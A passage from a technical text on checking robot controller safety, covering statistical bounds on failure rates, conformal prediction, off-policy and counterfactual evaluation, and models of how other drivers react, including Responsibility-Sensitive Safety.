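A failure rate measured in random tests depends on how the tests are drawn. Jiang and colleagues drew the needle's starting positions at random in three coordinate systems and ran 18,412 valid tests in each. The same controller failed in 5.1, 3.4 and 2.2 per cent of the tests, because a uniform draw in one system is not uniform in another. None of these rates applies to surgery unless real operations produce starting positions in the same proportions.

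They also tested one starting position in every cell of a 5,075-cell grid. These tests produced only three of the seven failure patterns they saw across all their tests. Positions within a single cell can behave differently, just as starts a few millimetres apart do for the cart with the spike.

### What a number of clean runs can support

To bound a failure rate, an engineer has to draw runs independently from the conditions the claim is about. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05:

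$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. Twenty clean runs give an upper bound of 14 per cent on the failure rate, 50 give 5.8 per cent and 300 give about 1 per cent. If the true rate were above 1 per cent, 300 clean runs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

The same reasoning applies when some runs fail, as they usually do. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson bound for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. With k failures in n runs, the bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5 per cent. For 300 runs, it is 1 per cent with no failures, 1.6 per cent with one and 2.1 per cent with two. In *CORE-RL*, a controller passes only if the bound is below a limit set for its use. Each bound applies to the noise level used in the test runs.

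Showing that a robot fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full simulation of a drone mission takes over 24 seconds, so three million would take one computer more than two years. A reduced model that keeps only the behaviour relevant to one safety rule takes under half a second per run, or about 17 days for three million. The resulting limit on the failure rate would apply to the reduced model, and only real trials can show how far that model's failure rate is from the drone's.

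If every start between 2 and 3 metres is equally likely and there is no disturbance, the cart with the spike collides in about 0.4 per cent of runs, so it would pass all 300 random tests about one time in three. The 1 per cent bound would be correct, but it would not mean that the cart is safe.

The runs also have to be independent. Three hundred trials in one afternoon with the same lamp and table provide much less information about other rooms than 300 trials in different rooms. If an engineer repairs the controller after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs used a different controller.

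### Conformal prediction for whole runs

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set how much space a planner should leave around a predicted run, a distance that a failure rate doesn't provide. The method does not require the prediction model to be correct or the errors to follow a particular distribution.

Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded runs of the cart that played no part in building its prediction model. For each run, the model predicts the distance at every second from the starting position. The score of a run is its largest error at any time,

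$$Z = \max_{0\le t\le T} |d_t - \hat d_t| ,$$

where the hat marks the prediction. The engineer then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest. For k calibration runs and an allowed error probability δ, *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives the rank of the score to use as

$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With k = 99 and δ = 0.05, r is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.3 metres, the next run stays within 0.3 metres of its prediction at every second with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If the prediction never comes closer than 1 metre to the wall, such a run stays at least 0.7 metres away.

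The proof relies only on symmetry. If the new run and the other 99 come from the same process, so that their order carries no information (a property statisticians call exchangeability), the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 0.95 probability of being in one of the first 95 places, which means it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99 scores.

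Using one score for the whole run avoids the common mistake of relying on a separate bound for each second. Over 13 seconds, separate 95 per cent bounds could fail at different times in different runs, so we could guarantee only a 35 per cent probability that all 13 hold together.

The number of calibration runs limits the confidence level. With 99 runs, the highest level available is 99 per cent, and r is then the largest score. A level of 99.9 per cent requires at least 999 runs.

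### What the 95 per cent refers to

The 95 per cent probability is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the draw of the 99 calibration runs, so the probability for the particular 0.3 metres the engineer obtained can differ. Some sets of 99 runs contain mostly small errors and give a bound that is too small. For continuous scores, the true coverage is below 92 per cent in roughly one calibration out of ten. The 95 per cent is also an average over starting positions, so the bound could hold almost always for starts near 2 metres and fail much more often near 3.

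A change in the surroundings breaks the symmetry. If the calibration runs were on a level floor and the new run is on a slope, the new error will probably be among the largest, and the rank formula no longer gives a valid bound. A new controller has the same effect because it may take the robot to states where the prediction model is worse. An engineer who uses the bound to improve a controller therefore needs new calibration runs.

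*JEPA-Shield* (2026) applies the method to a planner for an articulated vehicle with a trailer. A world model (a simulator trained on data) predicts the motion for each proposed trajectory. Each calibration run's score is its largest scaled error over all position and orientation values and time steps. The selected score sets the width of a tube around the prediction, and a plan passes if the vehicle meets every constraint throughout the tube. Orientation matters most for the trailer, because an error of 3 degrees moves the far end of an 8-metre trailer about 40 centimetres sideways.

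The planner chooses one plan from many candidates. If each of 100 candidates had a 5 per cent chance of leaving its tube, we would expect about five to do so. An overly optimistic prediction can make a plan look good, so the planner may well choose one of those five. *JEPA-Shield* therefore states that its guarantee does not cover all candidates at once, and that it covers the chosen plan only under the additional assumption that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

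The choice of calibration runs also changes the meaning of the guarantee. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a fallback controller takes over when a robot is about to spill a bottle. The threshold for triggering it is calibrated on runs that ended in a spill, so the guaranteed probability is the share of actions leading to a spill that trigger the fallback, not the share of runs without a spill. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) computes conformal sets for the future positions of a person's joints and passes them to a set-based shield. The shield still checks the geometry exactly, but its prediction of the person's position holds with a stated probability instead of in every case.

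### Estimating a new controller from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new controller would perform from runs that another controller made. It requires controllers that choose their actions with known probabilities. Write μ(a|x) for the probability that the old controller picks action a in state x, and π(a|x) for the new one. Under the new controller, a run τ has the probability

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t|x_t)\,P(x_{t+1}|x_t,a_t).$$

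The formula for the old controller is the same with μ in place of π. In the ratio of the two, the start probabilities and the physics cancel, which leaves

$$W(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t|x_t)}{\mu(a_t|x_t)} .$$

Let F(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The new controller's failure rate is then

$$\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)F(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\mu(\tau)\,W(\tau)F(\tau),$$

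which is the average of W·F over runs of the old controller. The engineer can therefore multiply each logged failure by its weight and divide the total by the number of logged runs, without a model of the robot's physics.

Suppose a delivery robot chose left or right at a junction with equal probability. In 1,000 logged runs, it went left 500 times and failed 10 times, and went right 500 times and failed 50 times. A new controller would go left with probability 0.9. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for right. The new controller's estimated failure rate is (10 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2)/1,000, or 2.8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the old controller.

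The same weights can correct a simulation that deliberately includes too many dangerous cases. If a gust occurs in one run in 10,000 but the simulator adds one to half of the runs, each failure in a gust gets the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. This works only if the engineer knows both probabilities, and with a genetic search the engineer usually doesn't.

### Why long runs use up the data

The weights multiply across steps. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the new controller picks one of two actions with probability 0.9, while the old controller picked it with probability 0.5. In the logs, the weight for each step is then 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Its mean is 1, but its mean square is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. The product of the weights over all 20 steps has a mean square of 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800.

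A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged runs by this figure to get the equivalent number of runs of the new controller, so a million logged runs are equivalent to about 50. The new controller would pick its preferred action all 20 times in about 12 per cent of its runs, but the old controller did so only about once in a million. Such a run has a weight of about 127,000 if it appears in the log, and if none appears, the estimate leaves out about an eighth of the new controller's runs.

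Researchers call this growth the curse of horizon. Weighted importance sampling reduces the fluctuations by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, but it introduces a small bias and cannot make up for the missing runs.

### Doubly robust estimates

Another approach trains a model to predict the outcome of each action and averages its predictions over the new controller's choices. This avoids large weights, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision, it is

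$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\mu(a_i|x_i)}\big(F_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where q̂ is the predicted failure probability.

Suppose the model for the junction predicts failure rates of 3 per cent for left and 8 per cent for right. For the new controller, this gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5 per cent. For the logged runs, the model predicts 15 failures on the left, where there were 10, and 40 on the right, where there were 50. The weighted correction is (−5 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2)/1,000, or −0.7 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 2.8 per cent again, although the model was wrong. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the result would also have been right, because the correction would have averaged zero.

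The method is called doubly robust because its estimate stays consistent if either the model or the weights are accurate (*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026). This guarantee does not hold if both are wrong. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly robust off-policy value evaluation for reinforcement learning*, extended the method to runs with many decisions by correcting the model's prediction at every step. When the model is good, the weights multiply only small errors.

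### Actions that are missing from the logs

Importance weighting works only if the old controller had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the delivery robot had always gone left, the weight for left would be 0.9/1 = 0.9 and the estimated failure rate would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per cent, when the true rate is 2.8 per cent. The estimate is too low because the log contains no right turns, so the calculation in effect counts them all as successes. Here an average weight of 0.9 instead of 1 would be a warning, but in long runs the average fluctuates too much to be reliable. A doubly robust estimate would use the model's prediction for right turns, but the log has no data to correct that prediction.

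Many robot controllers have this problem in an extreme form. The cart's network always commands the same speed at a given distance, so without a model, its logs can't be used to evaluate a controller that drives half as fast, no matter how much data they contain.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that off-policy evaluation can help choose between controllers but cannot validate behaviour that the logs do not support. Estimates improve when the new controller is similar to the one that produced the logs. In tests on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, importance sampling was the only method that consistently ranked controllers better than chance. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* describes these methods as a way to assess controllers without real-world tests. That claim is too strong for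 a new controller that does something the old one never did.

Engineers can make future logs more useful by letting a controller occasionally try other actions and recording the probability that it chose each one. A shield can keep these trials safe, but then the logs won't contain the actions it blocks.

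## What would have happened in one recorded run

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a different controller would do on average over many runs, but after an accident, people usually ask about a single run. For example, if a robot pushed a box quickly and the box fell over, they might ask whether it would have stayed upright if the robot had pushed it slowly.

A counterfactual query asks what would have happened in one recorded run if the robot had acted differently under the same circumstances. An interventional query asks what happens in general if the robot takes a given action, for example what share of boxes fall when it pushes slowly. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) calls interventional distributions forward-looking and counterfactual ones retrospective. Engineers can answer the interventional query by having the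 robot push many boxes slowly. They cannot answer the counterfactual query by repeating the recorded push at a different speed, because the friction and contact would be slightly different.

### Three steps on a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and an unobserved noise term. The cart's equations form such a model, with the disturbance w as the noise. The starting state and the disturbances together determine the whole run.

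Judea Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual query on such a model has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from the record.
2. Action: replace the action, or the whole controller, in the equations.
3. Prediction: recompute the run with the inferred noise.

The cart's log from the first section covered only one second and went from 2 to 1.45 metres. Suppose the log continues with 1.30 and 1.05 metres, and an engineer again wants to know where the cart would have been at half the commanded speed.

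| Second | Logged distance | Inferred w in the second before | Distance with half-speed controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.45 | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.30 | +0.075 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.05 | −0.10 | 1.35 |

The slower cart would have been at 1.35 metres after three seconds. The interventional query has a less precise answer. In a new run from 2 metres, with unknown disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second, the half-speed cart could end between 1.19 and 1.65 metres.

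The counterfactual answer assumes that the same disturbances would have acted on the slower cart. That assumption is wrong if a bump in the floor at 1.6 metres caused the first disturbance, because the slower cart would not have reached the bump in that second. A person recorded in the log might also have reacted differently to a slower robot, which is a major difficulty in reconstructing crashes.

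### Two models that fit every experiment

Each position in the cart's log is compatible with only one value of w. A record that a box fell is much less informative, because many combinations of weight, friction and contact lead to a fall.

Suppose experiments show that fast pushes topple half of all boxes and slow pushes also topple half. Each box, together with the exact circumstances of its push, belongs to one of four types. The table gives two possible models of how common these types are.

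| Type of box | Share if the same boxes fall | Share if different boxes fall |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at either speed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falls only if pushed fast | 0 | 0.5 |
| Falls only if pushed slowly | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never falls | 0.5 | 0 |

In the recorded run, a fast push toppled the box. In one model, the same boxes fall at both speeds, so a slow push would have toppled it too. In another, the boxes that fall when pushed fast stay upright when pushed slowly, so a slow push would have left it standing. Both models predict that half the boxes fall at each speed, so no experiment that pushes each box once can tell them apart, however many boxes it uses.

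Measuring the boxes can help determine how a recorded run would have gone with a different push. If all tall boxes fall when pushed fast and none fall when pushed slowly, and the recorded box was tall, a slow push would have left it standing. But some factors that affect whether a box falls, such as the exact point of contact, may not be in any log.

### Bounds from the two rates

The rates do sometimes narrow the answer. Let f be the share of boxes that fall when pushed fast, s the share that fall when pushed slowly, and q the unknown share that fall at either speed. Since q is part of both f and s, it cannot be larger than either. The share that falls at one speed or more is f + s − q, which cannot exceed 1, so q is at least f + s − 1. Among the boxes that a fast push topples, a slow push would also have toppled the share q/f. Therefore

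$$\frac{\max(0,\ f+s-1)}{f}\ \le\ P(\text{slow push topples it}\mid\text{fast push did})\ \le\ \frac{\min(f,s)}{f}.$$

For f = 0.9 and s = 0.3, q lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and the answer between 0.22 and 0.33, so the box would probably have stayed upright. The lower values apply if all the boxes that survive a fast push fall when pushed slowly, and the upper values if none of them do. When both rates are one half, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the experiments don't narrow the answer for this box.

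### The Gumbel-max model

Many analyses avoid a range by assuming one particular causal model. Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem of choosing one with an event that has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under the recorded action | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One way to produce these probabilities is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and select the one where a random number falls. Suppose the record shows outcome 2. If the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action a number in that range gives outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. Both orders produce the right probabilities for both actions, so both fit every experiment.

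The first answer is odd because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the outcome can change from the recorded one to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2, the recorded one, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the outcome could change to 4 but not to 3.

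Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j its own noise term g_j and picks

$$\text{outcome} = \arg\max_j\ \{\log p_j + g_j\},\qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j),$$

where p_j is the outcome's probability under the chosen action and each u_j is an independent random number between 0 and 1. To answer a counterfactual query, a program draws many sets of noise terms, discards those that do not reproduce the recorded outcome, and applies the new action's probabilities to the rest.

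With the rates 0.9 and 0.3, a fast push topples the box if the noise for "falls" minus the noise for "stands" is above −2.20. A slow push topples it if the difference is above 0.85. Every box that falls when pushed slowly therefore also falls when pushed fast, so the probability that a slow push would have toppled a box that fell under a fast push is 0.3/0.9, or one third, the top of the range. If both rates are one half, both thresholds are zero, and under the model a slow push would certainly have toppled the box too. The experiments allow any probability from 0 to 1, so this certainty comes entirely from the model. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish their model from other mechanisms that give the same probabilities.

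The estimated probabilities are a second source of error. In Oberst and Sontag's main experiment, a program learned a treatment policy for simulated sepsis patients from 1,000 recorded cases that left out blood glucose and diabetes. The new policy scored higher than the recorded one under weighted importance sampling, although it was in fact worse. In about 10 per cent of the cases, the patient had died but, according to the Gumbel-max analysis, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Inspecting one of these cases showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the model did not include glucose. An engineer could review a robot's logs in the same way, starting with the failures that, according to the model, another controller would have avoided.

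### Bounds over every compatible model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates bounds over all compatible causal models instead of choosing one. A Markov decision process is a model with a list of states, a list of actions and a probability for each possible next state. The boxes needed only four types, one for each combination of outcomes. In general, a type must specify the next state for every pair of state and action. A grid of 16 cells with four possible moves has 16⁶⁴ types, or about 10⁷⁷, too many for a program to search directly. Lally and colleagues prove that short formulas can always replace this search, and that the formulas need only the probabilities for the recorded step and for the alternative.

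Without further assumptions, their formulas give the same 0.22 to 0.33 for the box. Their main results add two assumptions to narrow such ranges. One is counterfactual stability. The other is that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the alternative case, and that an outcome which could have occurred but did not cannot become more likely. For the box, the lower bound rises to 0.30, the ordinary rate for slow pushes. (The range does not shrink to one third because the formulas apply stability only to the recorded outcome. The Gumbel-max model also satisfies it for boxes that a slow push topples.)

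The Gumbel-max model can violate the second assumption. In an example with three states, the recorded step went from state 0 to state 1 but could have led to any of the three. A step from state 1 ordinarily leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the record, the Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. This makes state 2 more likely in the alternative case, although the recorded step could have led there and didn't. The bounds leave the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6 when both assumptions are made, and run from 0 to 1 when neither is.

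For a run with many steps, the program calculates bounds on the probabilities at each step, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward within those bounds. The table shows rewards averaged over 100 recorded runs and widths averaged over 20. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Average width of bounds | Worst-case reward, policy from bounds | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
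|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, more predictable | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, less predictable | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |

The policy from the bounds has a higher worst-case reward in every row, but it was chosen to maximise that reward, so the size of the gap is more informative than the ranking. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes had a higher average reward, for example on one sepsis record that had ended badly. The bounds were 4 to 251 times faster to compute because the Gumbel-max method has to draw samples.

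These formulas treat the probabilities as known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends them to probabilities estimated from data. If trials show only that the fast rate lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and the slow rate between 0.25 and 0.35, the answer for the box widens to between 0.12 and 0.41. If all the rates lie within their ranges simultaneously with 90 per cent confidence, the bounds on the answer hold with the same confidence.

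More data narrows this range only up to a point. In the more predictable grid world, the researchers bounded the reward that an optimal policy would have earned in recorded runs of a worse policy. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with a model learned from 10,000 runs, and 241 and 389 with a million runs. Even with exactly known probabilities, they were 249 and 387. Averaged over all records, the counterfactual reward must equal the policy's ordinary expected reward of 333, which lay inside all three ranges.

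The 2026 method also finds the fewest actions that would have had to change to get a better result. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing a single action kept most of the alternative runs out of the fire, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, over 60 per cent reached the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary, so an engineer who relied on it might blame one action even though correcting it alone would not reliably have been enough.

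### Asking the question in temporal logic

Ordinary temporal logic describes what happens in a run under a fixed controller. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, add an operator that changes the controller at a chosen point in a recorded run. One of their examples is a robot that must reach a goal by a deadline and avoid obstacles on the way. With a limit of ten steps, the requirement is

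$$\varphi = \neg\,\text{unsafe}\ \ U_{[0,10]}\ \text{goal}.$$

If I stands for replacing the current controller with another, the formula

$$I_{@5}.\,P_{\ge 0.95}(\varphi)$$

means that if the new controller had taken over five steps before the end of the record, the robot would have met φ from that point on with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Replacing the 5 with 0 makes the change happen now, and the query becomes interventional. An engineer can also write a "regret monitor", which checks whether the new controller would have met a safety target that the current one missed.

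Kazemi and Paoletti check a formula by sampling. They draw Gumbel noise that reproduces the recorded steps, rerun the model with the new controller, and count how many of the resulting runs meet φ. They tested this on a four-by-four grid where the robot made a random wrong move with probability 0.1. A safer controller would have met the requirement more often if it had replaced the original at the start, and less often if it had taken over one step later. Sampling adds statistical error to each answer, and the answers also depend on the Gumbel-max assumption.

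*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory and uses no probabilities. In Lewis's theory, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when, among the cases where A is true, B is true in those most similar to the actual case. In the paper, the cases are infinite runs, and one run is closer to the recorded run than another if it requires only some of the changes the other does.

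Finkbeiner and Siber's example is a lift that moves back and forth between the bottom and middle floors. "If the lift had gone up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor" is true of this record, whichever action is changed. "If the lift had gone up twice in a row, it would have been on the top floor two steps after the start" should be false, because the two upward moves could have come later. Lewis's definition makes it true, because runs that change different actions cannot be compared in closeness, and the definition requires the consequence to hold in only one of the closest runs. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore define a stricter "would", which requires the consequence in all the closest runs, and a matching "might", which requires it in at least one.

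Sometimes there is no closest run. For the condition that the lift eventually only moves down, a run that starts its final descent later is always closer to the record. Under the definitions, the result for such an endless sequence of runs depends on whether the consequence holds from some point in the sequence onwards.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a program can decide whether such a statement holds for a record that ends in a repeating loop. But the computing time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the formulas become more complex, so they suggest simpler logics for practical tools.

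Some work uses "counterfactual" for a different question. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, look for the smallest change to a planning problem that makes a desired plan possible. For example, if the driver in a delivery task starts too far from the truck, the change is to start the driver at the depot. Their method doesn't require a recorded run or infer noise.

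### How a long alternative run loses its tie to the record

The noise can be inferred from a record only up to its last step. The cart's log ends after three seconds, when the slower cart would have been at 1.35 metres. One second later, it could be anywhere from 1.16 to 1.36 metres, because the disturbance during that second wasn't measured. Kazemi and Paoletti therefore use the inferred noise up to the end of the record and fresh random noise after it. After the record ends, the calculation is interventional and depends on the record only through the state the alternative run has reached by then.

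That influence can fade quickly. Without any disturbance, the slower cart would have been at 1.42 metres after three seconds, 7 centimetres farther from the wall than with the inferred disturbances. If both versions then undergo the same disturbances and stay beyond 1 metre, the gap between them shrinks by a quarter each second. After ten more seconds it is less than half a centimetre.

The link between the recorded run and an alternative run can also weaken before the record ends. In the three-state example from Lally and colleagues, the bounds with both assumptions leave the probabilities from state 1 at their ordinary values, so the recorded step gives no information about an alternative run that is in state 1 at that moment. Where the bounds are ranges, combining them over several steps widens them. If each of ten steps goes well with a probability between 0.8 and 1, the probability that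 all ten do lies between 0.11 and 1.

Stopping the analysis at the end of the record can also be misleading. If neither the recorded run nor the alternative hits an obstacle, the two controllers look equally safe, but one may have left the robot where it is more likely to collide a few steps later. Kazemi and Paoletti's operator can include those later steps, although its results for them describe typical futures from that position.

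### Avoidable and unavoidable failures in manipulation

When a robot arm pushes a block, the block's mass and friction are usually unknown. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a learned world model that infers such hidden properties from a recorded push and uses them to predict what another action would have done.

A neural network uses the history, the action and the observed result to infer lasting physical properties, such as the mass of each object and the friction between each pair. It also infers the noise of that particular step. Another part of the model builds a graph of which objects act on which for any given action. If the gripper pushes a red block into a blue one, the graph links the gripper to the red block and the red block to the blue one. If the gripper had grasped the red block instead, the link between the blocks might disappear. The model builds a new graph for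 each alternative action but keeps the inferred physics and noise.

To estimate the result of an alternative action, the model predicts how it would differ from the result of the recorded action and adds that difference to what the robot observed. Suppose the model calculates that the recorded push should have moved a block 12 centimetres and that a gentler push would have moved it 8, but the block actually moved 11. The estimate for the gentler push is then 11 − 4 = 7 centimetres, and any error common to both predictions cancels out. Objects that neither action reaches keep their observed positions.

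To separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, WhatIf calculates a regret. With ξ for the inferred physics and noise, J for the total reward and a_F for the actions the robot took, the regret is

$$R = \max_a\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J(\xi,a) - J(\xi,a_F)\big].$$

R is never negative, because the robot's own actions are among the candidates. Yang, Sun and Zhao attribute a failure to the choice of action if R is above zero, and treat the failure as unavoidable in that physical situation if R is zero. For a second attempt, the robot keeps the inferred mass and friction but assumes new noise, since the same disturbance will not recur.

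If the reward also counts partial progress, R can be positive because another push would have failed by less. The best action in hindsight may also depend on a disturbance that the robot could not have predicted, so a positive regret does not mean the robot chose badly given what it knew. A regret of zero may be wrong if the search for alternatives missed a better action.

The difficulty with the two models of the boxes also arises for continuous motion, as Yang, Sun and Zhao prove with a simple example. In one model, two actions both move an object by U, a random amount distributed symmetrically around zero. In the other, the first action moves it by U and the second by −U. Each action has the same distribution of results in both models, but the effect of switching from the first action to the second is zero in one model and −2U in the other.

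WhatIf's answer therefore depends on its assumptions about how actions and noise combine. Its training includes a consistency check: the model predicts an alternative result, infers the hidden quantities from it, and must then recover the original record. The check can expose some faulty models, but both models in the example pass it. The second model correctly infers U from −U and then reproduces the recorded result.

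The paper contains propositions and planned experiments but no measured results, so how well WhatIf sorts real failures is unknown. The planned tests copy a simulator at a recorded state and run another action with the same random seed. For each failed run, the researchers could then check whether the action that WhatIf recommends in hindsight would have reached the goal. This check is possible because the simulator's program fixes how the same random numbers affect each action, a relationship that experiments cannot determine for a real block.

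## How people, vehicles and objects would have responded

If a robot had acted differently, the people and vehicles around it might have too. A log contains only their response to what the robot did. In log replay, the simplest way to test a new controller on old data, the new controller drives the robot, but the people and vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does.

Suppose that in a log, a robot car drives at 15 metres per second and another car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. In the replay, the new controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The following car keeps its recorded speed, so the gap after t seconds is 20 − 2.5t² metres. After 2.8 seconds, the following car hits the robot car at a relative speed of 14 metres per second. A real driver who braked equally hard after one second would have stopped with 5 metres to spare.

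Replay can also hide a collision. Suppose that in the log, the driver behind slowed down because the robot signalled before changing lanes. If the new controller changes lanes without signalling, the recorded car still slows down and leaves a gap, although a real driver might not have.

Replay is accurate until someone has had time to react. In the braking example, the replay matches the real driver's behavior for the first second. Replay also works for parked cars and walls, as long as the robot doesn't hit them. Once others have had time to react, an engineer has to predict how they would respond, assume the worst case, or train a model on recorded data.

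### Models of other drivers

A reactive model replaces a recorded path with a rule that computes what the other driver does. The driver who brakes after one second is such a model, and the result depends heavily on its parameters. With a response time of 1.4 seconds instead of one, the same driver would have hit the robot.

Assuming a fixed response time is risky. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that people's response times depend on how the situation develops, and that people brake harder when a threat is more urgent. The point from which to measure the response time is also often unclear, for example when a car drifts slowly out of its lane and becomes a danger gradually.

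Regulators need some model of a driver. A proposed United Nations regulation required automated vehicles to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulation to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver would fail to avoid a given collision. The study leaves open whether its driver model is the right one.

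Models trained on large sets of driving data cover many more situations. But Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) note in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that these data contain few emergencies. A trained model may therefore reproduce ordinary traffic well but wrongly predict how a driver would react if a robot ahead suddenly braked.

Schumann and colleagues instead model how a driver notices and responds to a threat. Their simulated driver sees only how large the other car appears and how fast that apparent size grows, not the car's exact position or speed. It cannot detect growth below a certain threshold, so it responds later to distant cars. It predicts many possible paths for the other car, initially favouring those that obey traffic rules. As the situation departs from what the driver wants and expects, a measure of surprise accumulates.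 When the total reaches a threshold, the driver drops its current plan and looks for a new one, such as braking, swerving or both. The model therefore calculates the response time instead of taking it as an input.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car enters their lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third situation, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. The model closely reproduced when people responded and which manoeuvres they chose. However, it assumes that the other car does not react to the driver, so it would need further work to simulate two drivers who respond to each other.

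### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A worst-case rule avoids predicting what a driver will do and considers everything the driver could do within stated limits. The best-known rule set of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its rule for following another car sets the minimum gap as

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

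or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The front car may brake as hard as B at any moment. For a response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. The first three terms are the farthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

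In the replay example, both cars drive at 15 metres per second. If ρ is one second and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 38 metres. If the rear car did not accelerate and both cars braked equally hard, 15 metres would be enough. The recorded gap of 20 metres is safe under the second set of limits but 18 metres too short under the first. The formula does not determine which set to use.

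RSS also requires the rear driver to keep the gap, so if the robot brakes and the car behind hits it, the rear driver is responsible under RSS. If all road users follow the rules and the assumed limits hold, no collisions occur. But a driver who breaks the rules can still hit a robot that follows them, as with the "legal safety" of Pek and colleagues.

Another RSS rule requires caution where the view is limited. The robot must allow for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car at any speed up to a reasonable limit. If that limit is walking pace, the robot can pass the car faster than if it has to allow for a running child.

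A reactive model estimates whether the car behind would have hit the robot as it braked, whereas the RSS rule determines whether the rear driver had enough room even in the worst case, and who would have been responsible. Long worst-case gaps are hard to keep in dense traffic because other cars will move into a gap of 38 metres.

### Do learned world models follow the robot's action?

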